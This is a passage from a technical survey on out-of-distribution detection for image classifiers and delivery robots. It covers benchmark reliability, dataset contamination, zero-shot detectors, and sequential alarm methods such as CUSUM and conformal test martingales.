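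| Input and the robot's label | Flag any shift | Flag new classes only | Flag likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear weather, labelled "pedestrian" | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Pedestrian in clear weather, labelled "bicycle" | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Pedestrian in fog, labelled "pedestrian" | Flag | Accept | Accept |
| Pedestrian in fog, labelled "bin" | Flag | Accept | Flag |
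| Fallen power line, labelled "pedestrian" | Flag | Flag | Flag |

An error detector, which is meant to flag only the inputs the classifier gets wrong, conflicts much less with tolerance. If engineers improve the classifier in fog, the error detector has fewer foggy images to flag, whereas a detector of all shifts would still have to flag them. An error detector can also use the classifier's uncertainty about the label, because a classifier that gives "pedestrian" and "bicycle" similar probabilities is more likely to be wrong, even when the scene is familiar.

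The goal is related to *classification with a reject option*, in which a classifier may decline to answer. Fang and colleagues note that existing theory concentrates on mistakes with familiar data, while theirs also covers unfamiliar data. Including both makes the goal more relevant to safety, but it remains hard to reach, because the network that confidently labeled dogs as trucks would give an error detector no more warning than it gives a novelty detector.

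Whether an error detector should raise an alarm also depends on the classifier it monitors. One classifier may mislabel a foggy image that another labels correctly, so researchers have to report the classifier's accuracy alongside the detector's. The robot may also need to know about a novelty that causes no immediate error. If it correctly labels a new kind of gate as an obstacle, an error detector should not raise an alarm, even though the robot needs to learn how the gate opens.

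### The case for using imperfect detectors

A score can be useful even if it doesn't measure the probability that an input is OOD. At an FPR95 of 60%, a detector still catches 40% of unfamiliar inputs while flagging 5% of familiar ones. If one frame in 1,000 contains something new, then in 100,000 frames the detector would catch 40 of the 100 novel ones and raise 4,995 false alarms, or about 125 for each novel frame caught. That would be too many if every alarm stopped the robot for an hour, but it could be acceptable if an alarm only slowed the robot down and a missed novelty might be a live power line.

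Li and colleagues' results also suggest ways for engineers to improve detection. Across 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected unfamiliar images better. Among the most accurate networks, the pretraining data mattered more, and the best results on ImageNet-OOD came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which its images come. Those networks had already trained on the supposedly new classes, which makes their benchmark results less impressive. For a delivery company, though, this prior training is an advantage, because a network that has already learned to recognise power lines is more likely to have features that separate them from pedestrians.

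The errors are systematic, however. If a power line's features coincide with those of a pedestrian, the network will probably miss the power line in all ten of ten similar frames. An engineer therefore can't assume that a detector with a 60% miss rate will catch a hazard after a few more frames.

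## Whether benchmark results carry over to deployment

A delivery company that needs a detector will probably start from published rankings. Each ranking comes from a specific combination of familiar data, unfamiliar images and trained network, and all three will be different for the company's robots.

### OpenOOD v1.5

For years, researchers chose their own test sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* compares the test settings of more than 100 papers and finds no consistent pattern. Some sets, including the resized ImageNet photographs used to test ODIN, contained obvious artefacts that made detection trivial. The benchmark leaves those sets out and provides common tests and code for about 40 methods.

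| Familiar data | Near-OOD images | Far-OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard (980 classes from the larger ImageNet-21K), NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

For the CIFAR sets, "near" and "far" are based on what the images show. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so its groups are based on how well existing detectors performed. High scores on ImageNet's far-OOD group are therefore partly due to how the group was defined.

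Earlier papers often chose a detector's settings using the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate unfamiliar images for this, from classes that do not occur in the test. Its metrics are AUROC, FPR95 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The table gives AUROC for six post hoc scores, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

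| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

None of the six methods was the best on every benchmark, a problem that *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) had already raised. ASH is the worst of the six on CIFAR-10 but the best on ImageNet-1K. The nearest-neighbour score is the best on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images but second to last on ImageNet's. Progress has also been uneven. On ImageNet-1K, ASH improves on maximum softmax by more than ten points of AUROC for far-OOD images but by only two for near-OOD images.

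In the benchmark's full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K, most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. An outdoor robot will see familiar things in altered conditions every day, so the ordinary test probably overstates how well its detectors would perform.

The OpenOOD developers plan a second version that would add object detection, segmentation and language tasks. Researchers were still using version 1.5 in 2026.

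### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar set

A benchmark can also count correct decisions as mistakes if its "unfamiliar" set is contaminated, meaning that some of its photographs contain familiar objects. A good detector accepts these photographs, and the benchmark records each one as a miss.

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar images and 10% of truly unfamiliar ones. If 30% of the images in the unfamiliar test set are actually familiar, its measured FPR95 is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 10, or 35.5%. Even a detector that rejected every truly unfamiliar image would score 28.5%.

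Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected samples from 11 popular collections and removed images that contained ImageNet classes. They also built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, compared the full collections with the cleaned samples, using one strong classifier, EVA02-L, and the best of 21 detectors for each set.

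| Collection | Images left from a sample of 400 | FPR95, full collection (%) | FPR95, cleaned sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 288 | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| Places | 153 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Species | 172 | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| SSB-easy | 151 | 30.0 | 7.3 |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Average of all 11 | 247 | 22.6 | 12.2 |

Cleaning therefore eliminated nearly half of the apparent misses. However, *In or Out?* also found that many detector-classifier combinations failed even simple unit tests.

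SSB-hard lost almost half of its sample to contamination, and OpenOOD v1.5 uses the full collection as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet. Contamination probably explains some of the slow progress on that benchmark.

*ImageNet-OOD* is the other widely used clean set. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Its designers took the images from ImageNet-21K so that they would look broadly similar to the familiar images, and people checked them for ImageNet-1K classes.

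Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for the opposite error, unfamiliar objects among the supposedly familiar images. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Annotators agreed that 655 of these showed something identifiable from outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". On these images, the lowest FPR95 with EVA02-L was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

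The new set is unusually hard because each image had already misled the people who built ImageNet, and a robot would also meet easier things. Even so, the choice of unfamiliar images affected the result more than the choice of detector. With EVA02-L, the 21 detectors' results ranged from 65.0% to 87.2% on the new set, while the best result on each collection of images ranged from 1.2% to 65.0%.

### An audit across familiar datasets

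In July 2026, De la Jara and colleagues tested what happens to *zero-shot* detectors, such as MCM and NegLabel, when the familiar data change. These detectors need no training on the familiar data, so a company can apply one to any list of class names and might choose whichever did best on ImageNet.

The main audit used CLIP, seven detectors and 17 familiar datasets. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for seven of these datasets. GL-MCM extends MCM with evidence from separate image patches.

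| Familiar data | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97 | 40 | 16 | 97 | 96 | 0 | 45 |
| Paintings | 89 | 99 | 99 | 90 | 83 | 90 | 50 |
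| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean of 16 datasets | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

(The summary rows leave out a dataset of textures, because the unfamiliar images included textures from the same collection.)

Every detector exceeded 80% on at least one dataset. Random scores would give 95%, so several of these results are no better than chance. Mahalanobis distance had the lowest mean but was almost useless on ImageNet-1K. NegLabel was the best on ImageNet-1K but the worst on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

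A separate comparison covered three vision-language models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and PE-Core), five detectors and 13 groups of familiar data. The best detector depended on the model in seven of the 13 groups.

The audit also has a contamination problem. For 12 of the 17 datasets, De la Jara and colleagues took the unfamiliar images from ImageNet's OpenOOD collections without removing classes that overlapped with the familiar ones, so they describe these tests as stress tests. On the five datasets with their own unfamiliar sets, maximum logit never exceeded 75% and GL-MCM never exceeded 68%, but the other five detectors each exceeded 80% at least once. The reversals between ImageNet and the small-image datasets do not depend on the stress tests.

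### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two properties of the similarities *s* between an image and the class names:

level = max *s*ᵢ

sharpness = max *s*ᵢ − average *s*ᵢ

Level measures how strongly the best class matches, and sharpness measures how far it stands out from the rest. The table applies them to the pedestrian and power line from the earlier MCM example, and to a cluttered market stall.

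| Image | "Pedestrian" | "Bicycle" | "Bin" | Level | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Power line | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.030 |
| Market stall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.003 |

Sharpness and level cannot be calculated from each other. A detector based on sharpness would miss the power line, and one based on level would miss the stall.

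The maximum logit is the level, and MCM measures sharpness under the same high-temperature approximation that applies to ODIN. In the audit, replacing MCM with plain sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on the core benchmarks.

The familiar data determine which property is useful. An ImageNet photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 names much better than the others, so sharpness helps. MCM fails on EuroSAT's satellite images and Quickdraw's line drawings because CLIP learned mostly from photographs, and even familiar images in these datasets match no name sharply. When the familiar data are birds, level separates familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly, but MCM discards it. The number of names also matters, since maximum logit fell further behind MCM when De la Jara and colleagues enlarged the list of ImageNet classes.

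NegLabel's results depended on how well its nearly fixed list of WordNet words covered the unfamiliar inputs. Its FPR95 was 13.1 points better than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on MNIST.

Rozumnyi and colleagues provide separate evidence that the choice of words limits performance. On their 655 images, NegLabel with WordNet words had an average FPR95 of 74.6% across eight vision-language models. With 20 close relatives of each familiar class, suggested by a language model, the average fell to 58.6%, and the best single result was 51.3%. With the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average was 13.8%. The models could separate most of the images, but only with words that nobody would have in advance. On plants, the suggested relatives did much worse than WordNet words, with an FPR95 of 40.4% against 1.2%, so this list does not transfer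 either.

### A guard that combines the evidence

De la Jara and colleagues propose a wrapper, the Complementary Evidence Guard, that engineers can add to an existing detector. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the detector's own score, a level and a sharpness for each image. The last two also use evidence from separate parts of the image.
2. Convert each number to a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled familiar images.
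3. Use the lowest of the three percentiles as the new score.

One unusual value is enough to reject an image. Suppose the power line is at the 45th percentile for MCM and sharpness but at the 1st for level. Its new score is 1%. If the three values were independent, a threshold of about 1.7% would accept 95% of familiar images, since 0.983³ is about 0.95. With that threshold, the guard would flag the power line.

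On five datasets (two versions of ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST), the guard reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The average gives equal weight to ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised the average to 54.1%, so the gain did not come merely from adding more reasons to reject. The guard also made the choice of detector matter less. Among five detectors that use no added words, the gap between best and worst shrank from 29.9 points to 3.3.

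Even with the guard, MCM still accepted 53.9% of unfamiliar images on ImageNet-1K and 56.8% on CIFAR-100. De la Jara and colleagues had also developed the guard on smaller samples from the same five tasks. When they applied it unchanged to SigLIP2 and PE-Core, MCM's average improved on both models, but five of the ten individual results got worse.

A milder version of the guard keeps two thirds of the weight on the original score. Across nine model versions and three detectors, it never worsened a task by more than about one point, whereas the full guard worsened one task by 16. But its average gain was only 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full guard. De la Jara and colleagues also chose the weight after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent.

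### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Results can vary even when the familiar data, the network and the kind of unfamiliar object stay the same. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions using photographs without ink marks, then tested whether detectors detected ink. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

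Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks covering skin photographs, chest X-rays and factory parts. Most did significantly worse when the unfamiliar item did not look like the part of the image the classifier relies on. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit.

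Red and black marks might differ in other ways, such as size or position. To rule this out, the researchers altered the colour charts in the skin photographs, turning reddish ones black and giving the others the average colour of a lesion. For chest X-rays, they darkened the heart region and retrained the networks to test whether the effect depended on which image features the classifier had learned to use.

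The drop was larger for detectors based on features than for those based on the classifier's confidence. Anthony and colleagues suggest that changing an image's colour moves it along directions in which familiar features already vary widely, and the Mahalanobis score gives those directions little weight. Removing the colour-sensitive directions reduced the effect for several methods.

This result contradicts the usual assumption that unfamiliar things are harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. The effect applies to small or subtle items, but detectors easily found large colour charts of any colour. The study left out large pretrained models such as CLIP, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to zero-shot detectors. A company that tested its robot only with brightly coloured cables could still overestimate how well the robot would detect black ones.

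### Training recipes

Retraining the classifier can also change the ranking. Krumpl and colleagues (2026) found this with their 56 versions of ResNet-50 in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. In an earlier comparison, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, the gradient-based score GradNorm beat ViM on a network trained with added noise but lost to it on one trained with automatically chosen augmentations.

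A better classifier can make a detector worse. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results for ImageNet-200, adding blended images to the training data raised classification accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3%. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.833 to 0.841 for the maximum softmax detector but fell from 0.824 to 0.794 for ASH. By contrast, training with AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 0.782 to 0.822, the best result in the benchmark.

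Which score works best also depends on the severity of the shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that on convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images grew less familiar. An engineer who does not know how unfamiliar the robot's inputs will be cannot use this result to choose between the two kinds of score, but can test both.

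### Testing a detector for one deployment

De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average, and testing again whenever the familiar data or the model changes. Together with the other findings, this suggests a procedure for the delivery company:

1. Collect familiar frames from the robots' own cameras, on different routes and in different weather. Use some to set the threshold and others to measure false alarms.
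2. Collect several groups of unfamiliar images, and remove any that contain a familiar class. Vary the colour and size of the objects within each group.
3. Use some groups to choose each detector's settings and keep the rest for the final test. Include detectors that rely on different evidence.
4. Report the share of misses for each group, and give the worst result more weight than the average.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the network, its training recipe, the list of class names or the camera.

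A company choosing a detection method for its robots should look for the method's worst result among the conditions those robots face. Mahalanobis distance failed on ImageNet-1K, but that is little reason to reject it for someone who classifies only satellite images.

Images that users have already sent to a deployed system are a good source of unfamiliar inputs for testing it. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz et al., 2026) describes an app that identifies the architectural style of monuments. Over more than four years, users sent it blurred and cropped photographs, ordinary buildings, monuments in styles it did not cover, and pictures meant to fool it. A benchmark that draws its unfamiliar images from one tidy collection would not reproduce that mixture.

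Small groups make the worst result unreliable. If a detector's true miss rate is *p*, the standard error of an estimate from *n* images is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which is at most 5 percentage points for 100 images. If 20 groups of 100 images all had a true miss rate of 50%, the worst would typically appear to be about 59% by chance alone. The company should therefore collect more images for whichever group looks worst before rejecting a detector because of it.

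## Turning scores into alarms over time

A delivery robot whose camera takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its novelty detector flags about 1,800 familiar frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 contains something new and the detector catches 90% of those, it also raises about three true alarms an hour, or 0.18% of all alarms.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If a share *π* of frames is novel, the detector flags a share *d* of them, and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then

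share of alarms that are true = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*) *f*)

Catching every novel frame would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 0.20%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or three false alarms an hour, for half of the alarms to be true.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for computer security. He imagined a site that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Suppose the detector flags all 20. If it also flags 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records, a third of its alarms are false. If it flags 1 in 1,000 of them, about 98% are false. Axelsson expected a security officer to soon learn to ignore such a system, though he did not test this.

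### Setting a threshold from familiar data

Engineers can control the false-alarm rate with familiar frames that they held back from training. A *conformal p-value* compares a new frame with these. In the form that Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, with *n* held-out frames and a score *S* that is high for familiar inputs, it is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of held-out frames with *S*(*x*ᵢ) ≤ *S*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

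The 20 familiar frames from the AUROC example can serve as a small held-out set. Only one of them scored below 0.55, so the novel frame at 0.55 has a p-value of 2/21, or 0.095. The novel frame at 0.30 has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. If the robot flags every frame with a p-value of at most 0.05, it flags the novel frame at 0.30 but misses the one at 0.55.

A familiar frame gets a p-value of *α* or less with probability at most *α*, whichever score is used. This requires the new frame and the held-out frames to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so the new frame is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to *n* + 1. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.009% requires more than 11,000 held-out frames.

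The guarantee does not cover novel frames. A detector that scored frames at random would satisfy it and catch almost nothing.

The false-alarm guarantee also holds only on average over all the held-out sets that the engineers might have collected. With 99 held-out frames and *α* = 5%, one robot's actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 5%, which falls to 0.7 points with 999 frames. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of held-out sets, though these sometimes miss more novelties. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) proposes a similar correction for benchmark results, which makes the reported false-alarm rate deliberately conservative.

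If a person reviews the recordings after a trip, the company may care more about the *false discovery rate*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as the expected proportion of false rejections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the *m* p-values and flagging the frames with the *k* smallest, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the average rate at or below *q*. But flagging four novel frames in an hour's recording at *q* = 10% requires p-values of about 0.00001, which in turn require about 90,000 held-out frames.

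### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

A robot can also combine weak evidence from many frames. The classic method is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Here the score *s*ₜ is high for *unfamiliar* frames, and the engineer scales it so that familiar frames average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. CUSUM keeps a running total,

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* pulls the total back towards zero while frames are familiar. The table uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.

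| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One odd frame: score | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One odd frame: total | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lasting change: score | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lasting change: total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (alarm) |

*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) uses a more general form, which adds ln(*g*(*s*ₜ) / *f*(*s*ₜ)) instead of *s*ₜ − *k*. Here *f* and *g* are the score's probability densities before and after the change. If both are Gaussian with variance 1 and the mean rises from 0 to 1, this logarithm equals *s*ₜ − 0.5, so *k* = 0.5 is the natural choice for detecting a rise of 1.

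An engineer rarely knows *g*. *Quickest Change Detection with Diffusion-Integrated Scores* (Adibi, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) estimates both densities by adding Gaussian noise to samples from before and after the change. In a Gaussian simulation, its detector was nearly as fast as CUSUM with the true densities. The detector still requires samples from after the change, which a company could collect for a dirty lens but not for a change it has not foreseen.

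### One odd input or a lasting change

The odd frame in the table scores twice as high as any frame in the lasting change, but it causes no alarm. This is useful if the frame is a camera glitch and dangerous if it is the robot's only clear view of a power line. The robot can cover both cases by also running a rule that flags any single frame scoring above 3.75. If familiar scores are Gaussian, this second rule adds about three false alarms an hour.

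Many odd objects stay in view for more than one frame, so CUSUM can detect them too. Resetting the total after an alarm helps separate a passing object from a lasting change. Once the robot has passed the power line, the scores return to normal and the total stays low, but if someone has knocked the camera out of position, the total climbs again and soon triggers a second alarm.

### Delay against false alarms

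Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones. Guo and Su measure the first effect by the *mean time to false alarm* and the second by the *worst-case average detection delay*, which assumes the history before the change that makes detection slowest. The table shows this trade-off for *k* = 0.5, using a standard approximation for independent Gaussian scores. The delays in the table are ordinary averages for a total that starts at zero.

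| *h* | Mean time to false alarm | Delay if the mean rises to 1.5 | Delay if the mean rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34 seconds | 4.7 frames | 8.3 frames |
| 8.6 | 58 minutes | 9.3 frames | 17.5 frames |
| 10.9 | 9.7 hours | 11.6 frames | 22.1 frames |

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with *h*, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. Raising *h* enough to go from one false alarm every 34 seconds to one every ten hours adds about seven frames of delay for the larger change. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres a second, the robot would travel about 1.7 metres before the alarm.

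CUSUM can be similarly fast on more realistic data. An earlier paper by Guo, Su and others, *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), applied it to errors in predicting where nearby road users would go. Three versions with the same mean time to false alarm had worst-case average delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples. But CUSUM cannot make up for a poor score. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021) used it in simulated control tasks and found large false-alarm rates.

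### Estimating the probability of a change

Bayesian change-point detection instead calculates the probability that a change has already happened. The engineer supplies the probability *ρ* that a change begins at any given frame, as well as the densities *f* and *g*. The odds of a change are then

*O*ₜ = (*O*ₜ₋₁ + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*) × *g*(*s*ₜ) / *f*(*s*ₜ)

Suppose *ρ* is 1 in 10,000, the odds of a change start at zero, and every score after the change is 1.5. With the two Gaussian densities above, each frame multiplies the odds by about 2.7. CUSUM with *h* = 4 raises its alarm after five frames, when the probability of a change is only 2%. The probability reaches 56% after nine frames and 96% after twelve.

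This method explicitly includes the base rate of changes, which CUSUM accounts for only through the choice of *h*. Its output is a probability, which an operator can interpret directly. Some versions also keep a probability for each possible starting time, which helps estimate when the change began. However, the probability is only as accurate as the engineer's guesses about *ρ* and *g*, and a robot has little data on how often unforeseen changes begin.

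### Betting against familiarity

*Conformal test martingales* require neither *ρ* nor *g*. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) explains them as the capital of a gambler who bets that the data have changed. The gambler starts with 1 and chooses a stake *η*ₜ between −2 and 2 before seeing each p-value *p*ₜ. The capital then becomes

*M*ₜ = *M*ₜ₋₁ (1 + *η*ₜ (½ − *p*ₜ))

While frames are familiar, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no stake makes a profit on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the capital *ever* reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*. A monitor that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however long it runs. CUSUM, by contrast, will eventually raise a false alarm on an endless stream of Gaussian scores.

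If something lowers every p-value to 0.1 and the stake is 1, the capital grows by 40% a frame and passes 20 on the ninth frame. But while the p-values are evenly spread, the same stake typically loses about 4% of the capital a frame. After 4,000 familiar frames, which take less than seven minutes, the gambler would need about 550 frames with a p-value of 0.1 to recover the losses and reach 20.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, avoid most of this loss by dividing the initial capital among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each bets nothing until its starting time, so the gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. They tested this on a classifier's uncertainty about ImageNet photographs, which were severely corrupted after the first 8,000 images. With 1,000 reference images, the median detection delay was 51 images,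 compared with 245 for an earlier method that used a single gambler with adjustable stakes.

Their method's detection delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. They prove that some such growth is unavoidable for any monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it knows both distributions. A company that can tolerate an occasional false alarm may therefore prefer CUSUM for its steadier delay.

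### What to compare new frames with

The standard martingale ranks each frame among all those so far. If someone knocks the camera, the tilted frames join the comparison set and make later tilted frames look normal. A fixed set of held-out frames avoids this, but any peculiarity in that set affects every p-value. Bates and colleagues show that this can raise the false-alarm rate of Fisher's test, a common way of combining p-values. When there are three times as many new frames as held-out ones, and both numbers are large, a test with a nominal rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

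Liu, Prinster and Orabona subtract a penalty from each bet to allow for this error. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the dependence exactly. The *n* held-out scores divide the range of possible scores into *n* + 1 gaps. If *N*ⱼ of the first *t* − 1 new frames fell into gap *j*, the next familiar frame falls there with probability

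(1 + *N*ⱼ) / (*n* + *t*)

With 20 held-out frames, the first new frame has a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of landing in any given gap. If three of the first nine new frames land in the same gap, that gap is probably wide, and the chance that the tenth lands there rises to 4/30 (13%). The bets are fair under these updated probabilities.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with 20 held-out images, this method reached an 80% chance of detection after 28 images. The earlier single-gambler method with a penalty did not reach 80% within 5,000. With 50 held-out images, this method needed 20 images and the earlier one needed 94. Neither of the 2026 papers compares its method with the other's.

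Kuang and Xia also prove that a small held-out set limits how well any such monitor can detect changes. Suppose the monitor has 20 held-out scores and must limit false alarms to 5% for every possible distribution. If the mean of a Gaussian score moves by half a standard deviation, the monitor can detect this change with a probability of at most 72%, however long it runs, because new frames add no information about what scores looked like before the change.

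The kind of bet also affects which changes are detected. A bet on ½ − *p* detects only a change in the average p-value, which could stay at ½ if glare made some frames look more familiar and others less. In simulations where scores became more spread out around the same centre, such bets detected almost no changes within 1,000 observations, while bets on how far each score lay from the centre detected almost all of them.

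### Correlated frames

Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent frames. Suppose the robot wrongly flags 5% of frames on familiar streets and raises an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If frames were independent, it would raise about four false alarms an hour. If each flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another, as when a wet leaf stays in view, it raises about 230 an hour.

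Correlation also breaks the guarantee of a test martingale, because the frames of one trip are not exchangeable with frames from many different trips. A robot on its first foggy morning could get low p-values for an hour. One remedy is to calibrate on whole trips. The company replays 99 familiar trips, records the highest CUSUM total on each, and sets *h* to the fifth-highest of these totals. If trips are exchangeable, a new familiar trip has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, however closely its frames resemble each other.

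Guo and Su study traffic prediction errors, which switch between a low-error state and a high-error state that can each persist for some time. A single threshold tends to be too strict for one state or too lax for the other. Their version of CUSUM estimates the current state from each error and keeps a separate total and threshold for each state. In simulations where the next state depended on the current one, this cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps and raised the mean time to false alarm from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps. When the state never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps. These simulations assumed that the detector knew the distribution of errors after the change it had to detect. In a separate test, removing that knowledge lengthened the delay from 8.2 to 12.4 steps.

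### Slow drift

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives ageing equipment as one reason to monitor a system throughout its life. For example, a sensor mounting can deteriorate and vibrate more.

Slow drift may cause increasingly frequent alarms rather than a single clear one. Suppose haze on the lens raises the average score by 0.1 a month. With *h* = 10.9, the robot raises a false alarm about every ten hours at first, every 80 minutes after one month and every 13 minutes after two. An engineer who assumes that the detector has become too sensitive might raise *h* and hide the problem. Replacing the held-out frames every week would also hide it, because the reference would drift along with the camera.

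The company can instead keep the original frames and compare long-run average scores with theirs. The average of 10,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.01, so a rise of 0.1 would be easy to detect. If the frames are correlated, the recording would need to be longer.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona tested their monitor on gradual drift, although their theory assumes a sudden change to a fixed distribution. In those tests, the average score rose by 0.015 to 0.05 standard deviations per observation. At ten frames a second, it would rise by one standard deviation in two to seven seconds, which is closer to the speed of change when driving into fog than when a lens ages.

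### Changes that do no harm

An alarm from a martingale or CUSUM means that the scores have changed, but the change may not affect the robot's accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show that conformal test martingales do not generally separate harmful shifts from benign ones. In one simulation, a change in class frequencies lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Only a small fraction of 50 martingales detected the change, even when it followed a period of normal operation.

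*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) weights the comparison with earlier data so that a shift in the inputs alone (covariate shift) need not count as a change. Such a monitor can tolerate new weather and still react when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. But checking that relationship requires correct answers, which a deployed robot usually gets late or not at all.

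## Monitoring robots and choosing a safe response

A robot's mistake affects what it observes next, unlike an image classifier's. Suppose a delivery robot misreads a shadow and drifts towards the kerb. Its next camera frame shows the street from a position that is rare in the training data, so its *policy* (the network that turns observations into movements) is more likely to err again.

If a policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps and recovers each time, it averages one mistake in 100 steps. If its first mistake instead leads to situations where every later action is wrong, it averages 37. Most policies fall between these extremes.

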